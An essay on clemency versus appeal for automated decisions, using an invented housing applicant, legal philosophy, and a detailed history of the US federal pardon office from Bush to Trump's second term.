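# Human clemency and appeal for automated decisions: lessons from pardon boards

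## What clemency does that an appeal does not

Clemency is a discretionary decision to reduce or remove a penalty, even when the officials who imposed it applied the rules correctly. In the United States, presidents, governors and pardon boards hold this power. *Presidential Pardons* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) traces it to the English king's prerogative of mercy, which first appeared under Ine of Wessex around 700. An appeal is a narrower request for a reviewer to correct a decision because the facts, the rule or the procedure were wrong.

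The difference now matters well outside criminal law. Lenders, welfare agencies, employers and courts use automated decisions, in which a formula, risk score or AI system decides something about a person, or settles it in practice while an official signs. People can appeal, at least in principle, if their data was wrong. But a person may still have a good complaint, and no way to pursue it, when the data was right and the formula treated them exactly as its designers intended. A clemency channel would let that person apply to a human panel that can grant exceptions as well as correct errors. Pardon boards have long done a similar job, with mixed results.

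### The forms clemency takes

A pardon forgives an offence and usually restores the rights that a conviction took away. In the American federal system, it can come before any charge, and the recipient can refuse it. George Burdick, an editor at the *New York Tribune*, turned down a pardon from Woodrow Wilson so that he could keep declining to answer a grand jury's questions, and the Supreme Court held that he had the right to refuse the pardon.

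A commutation shortens or softens a sentence and leaves the conviction in place. Richard Nixon cut the union leader Jimmy Hoffa's 13-year sentence to six and a half years, with conditions. According to the US Justice Department's *What is the difference between a commutation of sentence and a pardon?*, a commutation does not imply innocence or remove the civil disabilities that came with the conviction. A reprieve only delays a sentence, as when Bill Clinton put off Juan Raul Garza's execution by six months. The nearest thing in administrative law is a stay, which pauses a decision's effect while someone reviews it. An amnesty is in effect a pardon for a whole group, such as the one Jimmy Carter gave to many who had evaded the Vietnam draft. It is the main example of class-wide relief, which covers everyone in a defined group without requiring each person to petition.

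All of these terms describe what happens to the penalty, but not why anyone would grant relief. The reasons vary widely. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 105*, James Wilson defended pardons before trial at the Constitutional Convention because the government might need an accomplice's testimony. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, lists less respectable motives, including bribes, fear of the powerful and labour shortages in distant colonies. Apart from those, clemency has three quite different tasks, which people often confuse.

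### One refusal, three complaints

Nora Pell is an invented applicant for a subsidised flat. Her city scores applicants with a simple points formula that uses no machine learning, and it turns away anyone below 60. Pell starts with 68 points, loses 15 for an eviction four years ago, and gets a refusal letter showing her score of 53.

Suppose first that the eviction happened to a different Nora Pell. An appeal corrects this error. The clerk restores the 15 points, and Pell then qualifies under the formula. The clerk does not judge what she deserves or whether the formula is any good.

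Now suppose the eviction is hers. Her landlord evicted the household after neighbours had called the police five times about her violent husband. The clerk finds no mistake in the file. But the city deducts points for evictions because evicted tenants are, on the whole, more likely to stop paying rent or damage the property, and her eviction does not suggest she will do either. She needs an exception, which is a departure from a rule's result because the rule, though correctly applied, does not fit the case.

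In the third version, Pell wrecked the kitchen and left owing seven months' rent, so the deduction is fair. She has since fallen seriously ill and is sleeping in her car between rounds of chemotherapy. An official who houses her anyway accepts that the result is fair but shows mercy because holding her to it would be too hard on her. Tasioulas reserves the word "mercy" for punishment, and refusing someone a flat is not quite that, but his reasoning still applies. In his account, a judge first settles what justice requires and only then asks whether exacting all of it would be excessive. He finds four traditional grounds for answering yes: a deprived upbringing, unusually severe pressures at the time of the offence, a grave misfortune that the punishment would make worse, and sincere repentance. Pell's illness falls under the third.

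In *Duffy* (1949), an English case that Tasioulas discusses, an appeal and clemency led to very different outcomes on the same facts. A woman killed her abusive husband after he had gone to bed. The appeal court rejected her plea of provocation because she had not suddenly lost control, and it upheld her murder conviction. But the jury had recommended mercy, and her death sentence was commuted to life imprisonment. She left prison in under three years. If the court was right about the law, neither upholding the conviction nor commuting the sentence was a mistake.

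The tasks also differ in what the applicant can demand. Pell has a clear claim to have an error corrected. Her claim to an exception is weaker but still a claim of justice, since the rule's own purpose supports it. She has no claim to mercy, which is undeserved by definition, as Kiel Brennan-Marquez put it in a lecture summarised in the UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*. American courts tend to treat every request for clemency as a request for mercy. In *Missionary Society v. Board of Pardons & Paroles*, the Connecticut Supreme Court repeated the long-standing rule that a prisoner has no right to judicial review when the board denies a commutation. So a prisoner with a strong argument that the rule doesn't fit their case has no more right to review than one who simply asks for kindness.

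Tasioulas argues that when officials cannot openly show mercy, they stretch the categories they do have and call something an excuse when it isn't one. A housing clerk who may only correct errors has the same temptation to report an error in Pell's file that isn't there. Pell would get her flat, but the city would be misled about its formula.

### Why a correct rule can give a wrong result

Aristotle gives the classic explanation in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argues that all law is universal, but that for some matters no universal statement is correct. The lawmaker therefore "takes what holds for the most part", knowing that it will sometimes fail. Aristotle attributes these failures to the variety of human affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker. His remedy is equity, which he defines as correcting the law where its universality makes it defective. The person applying it should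 say what the legislator would have said if present. He compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

In *Rhetoric* he adds that lawmakers leave some of these gaps because they fail to notice them. They leave others knowingly, because they cannot define the cases exactly and so must write as if what is usually true were always true. Pell's second complaint could easily involve a gap of the second kind. The people who designed the formula may have known that some evictions mean nothing but had no workable way to specify which.

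Aristotle's test constrains the reviewer considerably, because the reviewer must stay faithful to the rule's purpose. But while the test helps Pell in the second version, it doesn't in the third, where the designers would have refused her even if they had been present.

Alexander Hamilton's political case for clemency, in *The Federalist 74* (1788), was that criminal codes contain so much "necessary severity" that justice would look too bloody and cruel without "easy access to exceptions in favor of unfortunate guilt". He wanted as few restrictions on the pardoning power as possible. By his argument, even a country with a defensible criminal code would need exceptions that are easy to get.

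Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, bring the argument to rules that a computer derives from data. Designers of such rules typically optimise average performance and then report average accuracy, and neither number guarantees anything about a particular person. Cen and Raghavan describe four ways in which someone ends up as an exception:

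- People like her are rare in the data (sampling bias).
- The model is too simple to capture the pattern that applies to her (limited capacity).
- The designers trained it on one population and the operator uses it on another (distribution shift).
- The facts that set her apart are not among the inputs (partial observability).

Pell's problem is the last of these, even though her city's formula was made by hand. The formula has a field for an eviction but none for the reason. One human landlord might make the same mistake and another might not, but when many agencies use one rule, the same people lose every time.

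Cen and Raghavan derive a right from this. When a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker may not presume that the rule suits the person, and must rule out with due care that she is an exception before applying it. They break this inquiry into three elements.

Individualization concerns how much relevant information about a person the rule takes into account. More information usually helps, but if a system predicts by looking up similar past cases, each added detail leaves fewer similar cases to draw on.

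Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more information could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with all the information available at the time, because the outcome depends on things that have not happened yet. Even a perfectly individualized rule would be subject to aleatoric uncertainty.

The more harm a decision could do, the more individualized and certain it must be, while a trivial decision needs only a cursory check. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that decides at birth whether to confine a child for life, based on a prediction of whether he will commit murder. Even if the rule used every fact about the newborn, hardly anyone would think the prediction certain enough to justify the harm.

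To prove a violation of this right, a challenger has to show that nobody had good enough grounds for applying the rule to her. She does not have to prove that the decision was mistaken. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail before trial can never show that he would have come to court, because he never had the chance, and Pell, without a flat, cannot show that she would have looked after it. Cen and Raghavan also offer the reverse case, a rule that sentences people by coin flip, which wrongs even the people it is right about. To test whether the grounds were good enough, they propose a sequence borrowed from American employment discrimination law. The challenger shows a failure on one of the three elements, the operator may answer that doing better would demand significant resources or disproportionately harm others, and the challenger may then win by producing a workable alternative.

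The right Cen and Raghavan describe is a right to proper consideration, so a careful decision-maker can respect it and still refuse. Its weak point is that it depends on how serious the harm is, and they leave measuring that to other frameworks.

### The case for a better rule

In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, the eighteenth-century treatise that helped found modern penal reform, Cesare Beccaria thought clemency a virtue that belongs to the legislator and "ought to shine in the code, and not in private judgment". He saw every pardon as a tacit admission that the law was too harsh, in which case the law should be changed. Jeremy Bentham, in *The Rationale of Punishment*, added that pardons make punishment less certain, so legislators must make it more severe to deter as much. He also pointed out that the ministers who actually decided English pardons could not compel witnesses to attend, and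 that anyone could lie to them without risk.

The modern version is about equality. Ross Harrison, whose argument Tasioulas sets out, holds that mercy amounts to treating identical cases differently, and that a state, unlike a private person, must be able to justify its decisions by their content. Together, Beccaria's and Harrison's arguments create a dilemma for anyone who defends exceptions. If there is a reason to spare Pell, it applies to everyone in her position, and the city should write it into the formula, where it will also help women who never thought of sending a letter. If there is no reason, sparing her is favouritism.

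*When Mercy Discriminates*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, cites a study of clemency in thirty-nine American states that found non-white applicants were far less likely to get relief.

Bentham himself supplied the first part of the reply. He conceded that a legislator who could know every case in advance would be foolish to let anyone else suspend the punishment, but no legislator can, and so "he must rely upon some other". The city might, for example, amend Pell's formula to ignore any eviction that followed police calls about domestic violence. That clause would miss the woman who was too frightened to call the police, and it would clear the violent husband, whose eviction followed the same calls as his wife's. A further clause could fix both problems but would have gaps of its own. The city should improve the formula, but it would still need to make exceptions.

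Harrison's half of the dilemma also loses some force. Tasioulas replies that the grounds for mercy recur across cases, so an official can apply them consistently. Two applicants who both score 53 points can still differ in ways the formula does not record.

Abolishing discretion in one place tends to move it to another. Cen and Raghavan recount that when American states made the death penalty mandatory for certain crimes, many juries refused to convict. *When Mercy Discriminates* describes the same effect with mandatory minimum sentences, which many supporters had hoped would reduce racial disparities. Prosecutors gained the discretion that judges lost, and they brought charges carrying those minimums far more often against Black defendants. The equality objection is therefore strongest when discretionary mercy is compared with rules that everybody applies evenly, but such rules may not be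 available.

Still, the reply rests on incomplete foresight, which mercy does not require, so it covers less than its defenders tend to assume. Even if the city foresaw Pell's third situation in every detail and wrote a rule that refused her, an official might still want to relent. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy concludes that if mercy departs from justice, it is a kind of injustice and therefore a vice. *Mercy in Context*, from the same symposium, also cites Dan Markel's view that mercy breaks faith with victims as well as offenders. Tasioulas answers that justice is one value among several, and that a just penalty can also be cruel. That seems right for punishment, but it is harder to apply to a waiting list, where the flat that mercy gives to Pell would otherwise go to someone with 61 points who has done nothing wrong.

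The reply also doesn't settle who can recognise a misfit, or whether people who depart from scores get better results than following the scores would, which only evidence can decide. Nor does it remove luck. Tasioulas admits that where justice and mercy are both strong and neither clearly wins, the result may depend on the character of the judge who hears the case. He thinks legal rules for exercising mercy could reduce that dependence, but would compromise the judge's integrity to some extent. He holds that offenders have a right to present a case for mercy, but no right to mercy itself.

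### Thresholds, signed-off scores and language models

What counts as an exception depends on the kind of automated decision.

When a rule sets a fixed threshold, such as Pell's 60 points, anyone can read off the result it requires and see when an official has departed from it. This makes an override, meaning a human decision that replaces the system's output in a particular case, easy to identify. A mandatory minimum sentence has the same form, though a legislature wrote it and no computer is involved.

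When a person signs off on a score, the system on paper already has a human who can make exceptions, but it is usually impossible to tell from the signature whether that person considered one. Eric Loomis received six years in prison in Wisconsin after the sentencing judge consulted a commercial risk score whose method was a trade secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court rejected his challenge, partly because he could have denied or explained the information that went into the score. That reasoning answers a complaint of error, but Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence. Cen and Raghavan object that the court relied on the tool's general accuracy without asking whether it suited him.

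A language model, a system that reads and writes ordinary text, can take in the whole of Pell's letter, including the parts about the husband and the chemotherapy, so no detail is left out merely because the form has no box for it. But there may be no stated rule, and without one a reviewer cannot easily tell whether the model misapplied the standard, applied a bad one or declined to be lenient. Language models do not necessarily lean towards mercy either. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided, and precedent strongly influenced its decision. *Judge AI: A Case-Study of Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that a GPT model instructed to weigh sympathy still treated sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants alike.

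### Five questions for any channel

A petition for clemency helps only people who know they can file one and are able to write it. Class-wide relief avoids this problem, but someone has to define the class, and that definition will again fit some cases badly.

Hamilton wanted one person to decide on pardons. He argued that people feel responsibility most strongly when they don't share it, and that someone who knows a life depends on his word alone will be scrupulous about refusing and, for fear of blame, careful about granting. Members of a group "might often encourage each other in an act of obduracy". He also valued speed, since a well-timed offer of pardon can restore peace in a rebellion. His psychological claims are speculative, and he was arguing mainly against giving the power to a legislature, not to a board of five. But he did identify a real danger in any panel whose members can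 each blame the others for a refusal.

A clemency body can decide whether to make an exception to a rule by asking Aristotle's question about the rule's purpose. Mercy needs separate grounds. If the body has not said whether it is granting exceptions or mercy, it will find it hard to explain why one applicant succeeded and another did not.

A review body can be captured, meaning controlled by a party with a stake in its results, so it matters who can remove the decider. Hamilton granted that a president might be complicit in the treason he was asked to pardon. His contemporary Edmund Randolph, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, warned that the traitors "may be his own instruments". A housing department that hires and fires the people who review its formula has this kind of control, whatever its intent.

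Arbitrariness means treating like cases differently for no reason the decision-maker could defend. An official can defend almost any single grant of clemency, so a checker can detect arbitrariness only by comparing many decisions, refusals as well as grants.

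## The US federal pardon office: slow review, hidden criteria and political bypass

The president alone decides federal clemency in the United States, but since the late nineteenth century most presidents have had the Justice Department screen the petitions first. The department worked slowly and tended to recommend refusal. Since January 2025 President Donald Trump has largely bypassed it, which has made clemency quicker for people who can reach him but has done little for anyone else.

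### The route of a petition

A prisoner who wants a commutation sends her petition to the Office of the Pardon Attorney, a small unit inside the Justice Department. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the Department’s Clemency Initiative* (2018) describes the next steps. A staff lawyer checks that she has started her sentence and has no appeal or other remedy left. (Someone seeking a pardon normally has to wait five years after release.) The lawyer collects prison and probation records and may ask the FBI for a background investigation. If the petition looks strong, the lawyer also consults the judge who sentenced her and the US Attorney, the federal prosecutor whose office won the conviction. Department policy gives US Attorneys 30 days to reply and gives their views "considerable weight".

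The pardon attorney then sends a proposed recommendation to the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official. The deputy's staff assess the case again, and the deputy can ask for a different recommendation. The signed recommendation goes to the White House Counsel, the president's lawyer, and then to the president. A prisoner who is refused can apply again after a year.

In an earlier audit, in 2011, the Inspector General found that the whole process took nearly two years on average. Petitions spent almost five months with the Deputy Attorney General and nine at the White House, so more than half the wait came after the pardon office had finished.

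Long chains of review also distort information. Clarence Aaron, a federal prisoner, asked George W. Bush for a commutation. The pardon attorney at the time, Ronald Rodgers, misreported the prosecuting office's views to the White House and described the sentencing judge's opinion ambiguously. The deputy attorney general's staff failed to correct this, and Bush denied the request in 2008 without accurate information. Barack Obama commuted the sentence five years later.

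Many petitioners get no decision from the president they wrote to. The Office of the Pardon Attorney's *Past Clemency Action and Statistics (2009-2025)* gives the outcomes for petitions received during each of three presidencies. The office closes a case when, for example, the petitioner dies or leaves prison.

| President | Petitions received | Granted | Denied | Closed without a decision | Left for the next president |
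|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 36,544 | 5% | 52% | 12% | 31% |
| Trump, first term | 12,078 | 1% | 1% | 22% | 76% |
| Biden | 14,867 | 6% | 37% | 26% | 31% |

### Advice from the department that prosecuted

Samuel Morison, who worked in the pardon office from 1997 to 2010, told Law360 in February 2026 that the Justice Department "is a party to every single case." Mark Osler, a law professor at the University of St. Thomas, similarly complained that the system relies on the department to undo its own actions. This is capture in the sense used earlier, because the office that screens clemency requests answers to an institution with a stake in refusing them.

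James Cole, Deputy Attorney General until January 2015, gave the Inspector General a good reason for consulting prosecutors. They may know things that never reached the court record. Prosecutors who believe a man is violent but can't prove it may charge him with a lesser crime, and a president thinking of freeing him ought to know that. This is a reason to take evidence from prosecutors, but it doesn't justify letting their department control what the president sees.

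That control matters a great deal when a president relies on advice. Until 2016 the deputy generally sent the White House one recommendation, even when the pardon attorney disagreed. The department then began to send both views, but Obama never granted a petition that the deputy opposed and the pardon attorney supported.

Prosecutors could also hold up a petition by not replying. On 1 December 2016, the pardon office was waiting for 580 overdue responses from US Attorneys. It stopped waiting for some of them and sent the White House 72 recommendations without the prosecutors' views. Obama granted 51. The Inspector General worried that Obama had missed something relevant in those cases. This is possible, but some of the replies may have arrived before he decided.

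### Race and pardons under George W. Bush

George W. Bush's advisers said he relied almost exclusively on the pardon office's recommendations, so his decisions are a fair test of the office. In 2011 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used a freedom-of-information request to get the names of 1,729 people whom Bush had refused a pardon. It added the 189 he had pardoned, drew a random sample of 500, and analysed 494 of them.

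ProPublica's *Presidential Pardons Heavily Favor Whites* found that Bush had pardoned 12 percent of the white applicants in the sample, 10 percent of the Hispanic applicants and none of the 62 Black applicants. At the white rate, about seven of those 62 would have succeeded. Bush did pardon seven Black applicants outside the sample. Scaling the sample up to the full list gives roughly 240 Black applicants, so seven pardons is a rate of about 3 percent, and ProPublica put the range at 2 to 4 percent. After controlling for type of crime, severity of sentence and other factors, ProPublica still found that white applicants were nearly four times as likely to succeed as minorities.

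The comparison between white and minority applicants is more reliable than the one for Black applicants alone. ProPublica's *Parsing Presidential Pardons* notes that the sample included too few Black applicants for that result to be statistically significant. The reporters also couldn't establish the race of 20 applicants, all of whom Bush had refused. They reran the analysis counting all 20 as white and then all 20 as Black, and neither version significantly changed the finding.

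Married applicants also did better than single ones. A lawyer who takes marriage as a sign of a settled life may favour one racial group without thinking about race. But race remained one of the strongest predictors of a pardon after ProPublica controlled for marital status and money troubles. The remaining explanations are bias or something in the files that the reporters could not measure, such as how sincere an applicant's remorse seemed.

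In 2012 the government commissioned a study of how the office evaluates petitions, and it received the study nine years later, *Statistical Analysis of Presidential Pardons* (Pace, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). The Collateral Consequences Resource Center summarized its reading of the result in the title of its article, *Study reveals potential for racial bias in presidential pardon process*.

### Six criteria, and several more

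In 2010 Congress narrowed the gap between sentences for crack and powder cocaine. Under the old law it took 100 times as much powder as crack to trigger the same mandatory minimum, and under the new law it took 18 times as much. Beccaria wanted better laws in place of pardons, but Congress did not apply this improvement to people already in prison.

In April 2014 the Justice Department invited such prisoners to ask Obama for commutations. Its Clemency Initiative would give priority to those who met all six of these criteria:

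- They would probably have received a substantially shorter sentence in 2014.
- They were non-violent, low-level offenders without significant ties to large criminal organisations.
- They had served at least ten years.
- They had no significant criminal history.
- They had behaved well in prison.
- They had no history of violence, before or during their imprisonment.

Officials soon disagreed about how strictly to apply this list of criteria. Cole told the Inspector General that the criteria were "hard and fast". Deborah Leff, who became pardon attorney that April, treated them as matters of judgment, and her staff could not see how else to apply some of them. Until 2016, the staff had no clear answer on how many misdemeanours made a criminal history significant. A White House memo called the criteria "factors to take into account", while the notice to prisoners said the Initiative "is limited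 to" people who met all six. Cole had cited eight people whose sentences Obama commuted in December 2013 as examples of the cases he wanted, but they would not have qualified under his strict reading. Some had run drug rings, and a few appeared to have violent pasts.

Cole also applied rules that were not on the list. He ruled out prisoners who could ask a court for a shorter sentence under new sentencing guidelines, and prisoners whose judge had already sentenced them below the guideline range. The Obama administration also decided, without announcing it, not to consider non-citizens, who made up about a quarter of all federal prisoners. Cole reasoned that the department should spend its limited resources on people who would return to American communities, while non-citizens would face deportation. The policy was defensible, but because it was not public, nobody outside could challenge it,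 and non-citizens kept filing petitions that the pardon office kept processing. In Obama's last year the department did recommend clemency for about 31 non-citizens serving life sentences, and in January 2017 it sent the White House a list of 112 more, but Obama refused them all.

The department told prisoners about the Initiative by sending a survey to every federal inmate, although the prison bureau's database could have identified those who had served ten years. Cole was not sure why the survey went to everyone, but he mentioned a fear that a targeted mailing would miss qualified people and lead to lawsuits. The bureau forwarded 35,717 completed surveys to Clemency Project 2014, a coalition of volunteer defence lawyers, which judged 22,349 of those prisoners ineligible.

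The Inspector General fairly blames the survey for drawing so many weak petitions that strong ones were hard to find. But a narrow mailing in 2014 would have used the strict criteria that the department relaxed two years later, so it would have left out some of the people who were eventually released. The wide mailing also missed people. More than 26,000 prisoners opened the electronic survey and never submitted it, including 333 who had answered all 13 questions. No one followed up until the Inspector General asked. The department then found 207 people in this group who had not yet petitioned and seemed worth encouraging to do so, and another 62 among prisoners who were illiterate, disabled or spoke neither English nor Spanish. The prison bureau could have searched its own records, told likely candidates that they seemed to qualify, and still let everyone else petition.

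The volunteer lawyers also caused difficulty, because Cole expected them to filter cases for the government while they saw themselves as advocates for anyone who asked. Sally Yates, who succeeded Cole, accepted that their professional ethics required this. Until July 2015, the lawyers also lacked the pre-sentence reports, which belong to the courts and set out a prisoner's history. They filed 44 petitions in the first half of 2015 and 1,080 in the first half of 2016.

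### How the backlog cleared

Obama had issued 175 commutations under the Initiative by the end of 2015 and 1,696 by 20 January 2017. The department sent the White House 1,755 recommendations through the end of 2015 and another 12,137 between then and 20 January 2017, or about a thousand a month in the later period.

Staffing partly explains the slow review. In early 2014 the pardon office had 15 positions, seven of them for lawyers, the same as in the mid-1990s. The Justice Department first sent 78 part-time helpers, but they slowed the permanent staff down, as many came one day a week, knew little criminal law and needed retraining on the office's database each time. In April 2016 ten prosecutors arrived full-time for a year and nearly doubled the number of lawyers working on commutations. Lawrence Kupers, the deputy pardon attorney, said that 20 full-time people in place of 100 part-timers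 "would have done it".

The office also changed the order of its work. Leff had insisted on a response to every petitioner, in order of arrival, because people who ask the president for mercy have reason to expect that someone will look at their request. She resigned in January 2016, complaining that the department had broken its promise of resources. Robert Zauzmer, a prosecutor from Philadelphia, took over and put strong candidates first. He sent refusals straight to the White House without the deputy's review, gave US Attorneys a short form to fill in, and replaced couriers with email. The deputy's office dropped its requests for paperwork on trivial prison offences. (One prisoner had taken an extra sausage from the cafeteria.)

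The third change, to the criteria, raised the number of grants more directly. Yates got permission to apply them flexibly. The office began to count time off for good behaviour towards the ten years, and it could recommend a shorter sentence as well as immediate release. All the changes happened within a few months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The episode still complicates the objection about prosecutors, because the department kept its control throughout and a career prosecutor pushed for leniency, including for the non-citizens.

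The speed caused problems for some applicants. From September 2014 the office stopped work on pardons for about 14 months to concentrate on commutations. Leff wanted to tell the applicants about the pause, but by her account the deputy's office told her not to. In the last weeks the White House also overlooked about 400 recommended refusals, so those prisoners got no answer.

The office had recommended refusing more than 3,000 people under the old, strict criteria. Zauzmer went back over their cases, mostly by reading a summary that the office's software had capped at 1,000 characters. He and a colleague sent 85 petitions for full reconsideration, and he estimated that 20 to 30 of those people received clemency. He thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone had lost out, but the senior lawyer who worked with him knew of a handful who had. Her account is more convincing, because the people who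 wrote the summaries were explaining a refusal under the old criteria and had little reason to record facts that only mattered later. A proper re-review would have meant reopening the files, and there was no time for that.

### Going around the office

Presidents had bypassed the office before. Bill Clinton pardoned the fugitive financier Marc Rich in 2001 after Rich's associates made donations and lobbied for him. In Trump's first term, fewer than half of the people who got clemency had applied through the office.

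Trump began his second term by granting clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 7 March 2025 he dismissed the pardon attorney, Elizabeth Oyer. She says he did so after she refused to recommend restoring gun rights to the actor Mel Gibson, a Trump supporter, but the Justice Department has denied the connection. Her successor, Ed Martin, a political ally of Trump, summed up his approach as "No MAGA left behind". Trump also appointed a White House "pardon czar", Alice Marie Johnson, whose life sentence for a drug offence he had commuted in 2018.

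ProPublica reported that by November 2025, only 10 of roughly 1,600 pardon recipients had filed petitions with the pardon office. Most of the recipients were Capitol defendants, but even among the rest, only about 10 in 100 had filed.

*Forget the DOJ; For a Trump pardon, call 'Bobby' and other influencers*, a June 2026 Reuters investigation by Taylor, Prentice and colleagues, used a slightly different measure. It found that 96 percent of the second-term grants went to people who did not meet the department's guidelines, compared with 14 percent in Trump's first term and under 1 percent under Joe Biden. Capitol defendants again make up most of the total, but the rounded figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the other recipients did not meet the guidelines either. The comparison also favors Biden because nearly all his grants were commutations, which do not require the five-year wait.

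The same reporters identified 290 people who had advocated for 197 successful recipients. At least 110 of the advocates were known Trump allies. Sources told the reporters that intermediaries with proven access can charge up to $2 million. Formal lobbying looks like a poor investment by comparison. Two successful recipients disclosed hiring registered lobbyists, while another 26 people spent nearly $1.9 million on lobbyists and did not receive clemency. Because the reporters started from successful cases, their count can't show how much an advocate improves someone's chances. They also note that a president commits no crime by pardoning a donor unless there is an explicit deal.

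The case of Scott Jenkins is close to a controlled comparison. A jury convicted Jenkins, a Virginia sheriff and outspoken Trump supporter, of taking bribes from businesspeople he appointed as deputies. Trump pardoned him in May 2025, after the political consultant Roger Stone and others urged it. Three people who pleaded guilty to paying the bribes and cooperated with the FBI got no clemency. Stone told Reuters he found their testimony flawed. Even so, it is hard to think of a principle that would excuse the official who took the bribes but not the people who paid them.

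The informal route has also reached people the office would never have noticed. John Moore, a Florida diver, was convicted of stealing fishing gear when he thought he was freeing sharks from an illegal catch. Two libertarian organisations wrote about him, a congressman raised the case at a hearing, and the White House called his lawyer before he had asked for anything. Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had disabled emissions controls on diesel trucks, was pardoned in November 2025 after friends wrote to the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. A White House lawyer then asked the Lakes whether they knew of similar cases.

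That request may have had results. Trump granted 63 pardons and commutations on 3 December 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations* (2026), and nine of the pardons were for violations of the Clean Air Act, the law Lake had broken. The department had already stopped prosecuting tampering cases like his. Whatever the policy's merits, using Lake's case as a reason to help others like him is more even-handed than what happened to the men who bribed Jenkins. ABC News' *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals* (2026) reports that the White House did not immediately release a full list of names, and that the network had asked how the White House chose the recipients.

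Meanwhile, the backlog grew from 11,664 applications in July 2025 (Office of the Pardon Attorney, 2025) to about 20,000 by June 2026, according to Oyer. Trump denied nearly 6,000 applications in July 2026. In August, the House Judiciary Democrats (2026) reported that nearly 14,000 were still pending.

That report is partisan. It calls the new system "Pardons, Inc." and accuses Trump of selling clemency to the highest bidder, but much of its evidence comes from news organisations, including Reuters. Its most useful addition is an estimate that Trump's grants have cancelled nearly $1.7 billion in restitution, fines and forfeitures. The White House called an earlier version of the Democrats' estimate "pointless".

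The White House says that the Constitution gives the pardon power to the president alone and that his lawyers review every request. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that he was most interested in people whom Biden's Justice Department had "over-prosecuted". In NOTUS's *‘It’s Chaos’*, an official said that the process "may seem chaotic" but is defined, and another source said that aides had stopped some pardons after finding that someone would profit directly. The White House is right about the Constitution, and no president has to follow the Justice Department's guidelines. The department's claim that there has been "no departure" from its long-standing process is much harder to accept, because Law360 could not find Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, or several other prominent recipients in the department's database of applicants.

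### Pardoning relatives and approving categories

Biden also bypassed the pardon office. In December 2024 he pardoned his son Hunter, who had recently been convicted on gun and tax charges, after publicly promising not to. On his last day as president he pardoned two brothers, his sister and two of their spouses, none of whom faced federal charges. Biden said that prosecutors had singled Hunter out because of his father, and that his relatives needed protection from politically motivated investigations. Trump gives much the same reason for many of his grants. Biden may have been right about the risk, but a father cannot judge impartially whether the government has treated his son unfairly, and the pardons needed no one else's approval.

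A separate problem with his larger grants is that he approved standards for whole groups rather than each name. The Associated Press counts 4,165 commutations by Biden, and according to the Office of the Pardon Attorney only 1,118 went to people who had applied through it. Most of the rest went to people in two groups. In December 2024 he commuted the sentences of nearly 1,500 people whom the prison bureau had moved to home confinement during the pandemic, and in January 2025 those of nearly 2,500 drug offenders. Biden told *The New York Times* in July 2025 that he had made every decision, but prison officials kept sending new information about individuals and his staff adjusted the lists. An autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, signed the final versions.

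In March 2025, Trump declared that pardons Biden had signed by autopen were void. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, in a report as partisan as the Democrats', argued that aides had acted without documented authority. The objection to the autopen is the weaker part of the complaint. The Justice Department advised in 2005 that a president may sign a bill by directing someone else to affix his signature, and it's hard to see why clemency would require more. The more important question is whether the president made the decision that the signature records.

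When a president approves clemency for a category of people and staff match names to it without looking further, nobody has decided whether each person should receive it. The same is true when the officials in Nora Pell's city approve a points formula. Both methods can produce bad results in individual cases. The home-confinement group included Michael Conahan, a former Pennsylvania judge who had taken kickbacks in a scheme that sent children to private detention centres. He met the criteria, but a person who read his file and had the power to remove him might well have questioned his inclusion.

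Trump's Capitol clemency also went to a category of people, defined by an event rather than by what each person had done there. It covered people who had assaulted police officers as well as people who had walked through an open door. By December 2025 a watchdog group had counted at least 33 recipients who had been rearrested, charged or sentenced for other crimes. That is about 2 percent of recipients, too low a figure to prove much about vetting, but nobody could have known the figure in advance because nobody had reviewed the individuals.

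In arguing for a single decider, Hamilton assumed that this person would feel that a particular life depended on his word, and no one can feel that about 2,500 names. Even so, approving a category is easier to justify when it grants relief than when it imposes a penalty. A person wrongly left out of a generous category is no worse off than before and can still petition, if someone is reading petitions. The harm from wrongly including someone falls on victims and the public, which is a reason for staff to check every name against the purpose of the category and send doubtful ones back to the president.

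### A commission that only advises

In the autumn of 2018 Osler and Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, went to the White House to propose a replacement for the pardon office. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, had invited them. Their plan would have moved the review of petitions from the Justice Department to the president's executive office. A bipartisan commission would have made recommendations directly to the president, as President Gerald Ford's clemency board did after the Vietnam War. Kevin Sharp, a former federal judge who attended, told ProPublica that the members would have included people from both the prosecution and the defence. Sharp said Kushner seemed to agree, but the idea then lapsed.

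Representative Ayanna Pressley proposed a similar plan in the FIX Clemency Act of 2021. The bill would have abolished the pardon attorney's office and created an independent board to vet applications and advise the president. It stalled, which Osler attributes partly to resistance from the Justice Department, which did not want to give up its role.

Neither plan could have stopped Trump. The Constitution lets the president pardon without consulting anyone, so Congress cannot require a board's approval by ordinary legislation. If the FIX Clemency Act had been law in January 2025, Trump could still have pardoned the Capitol defendants on his first day and taken Roger Stone's advice about the sheriff. A board that published its recommendations would at least have made it obvious when he ignored them.

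A commission would make more difference under a president who listens to advice. Bush took nearly all his advice from the pardon office, and Obama never overrode a deputy who said no. Under presidents like these, the people who write the recommendations come close to deciding the cases, so it matters a lot whether they work for the prosecution. But an independent commission could still be short of staff. When Obama's budget proposed to raise the pardon office from 22 positions to 46, congressional appropriators refused, and they could also refuse to fund a commission's staff.

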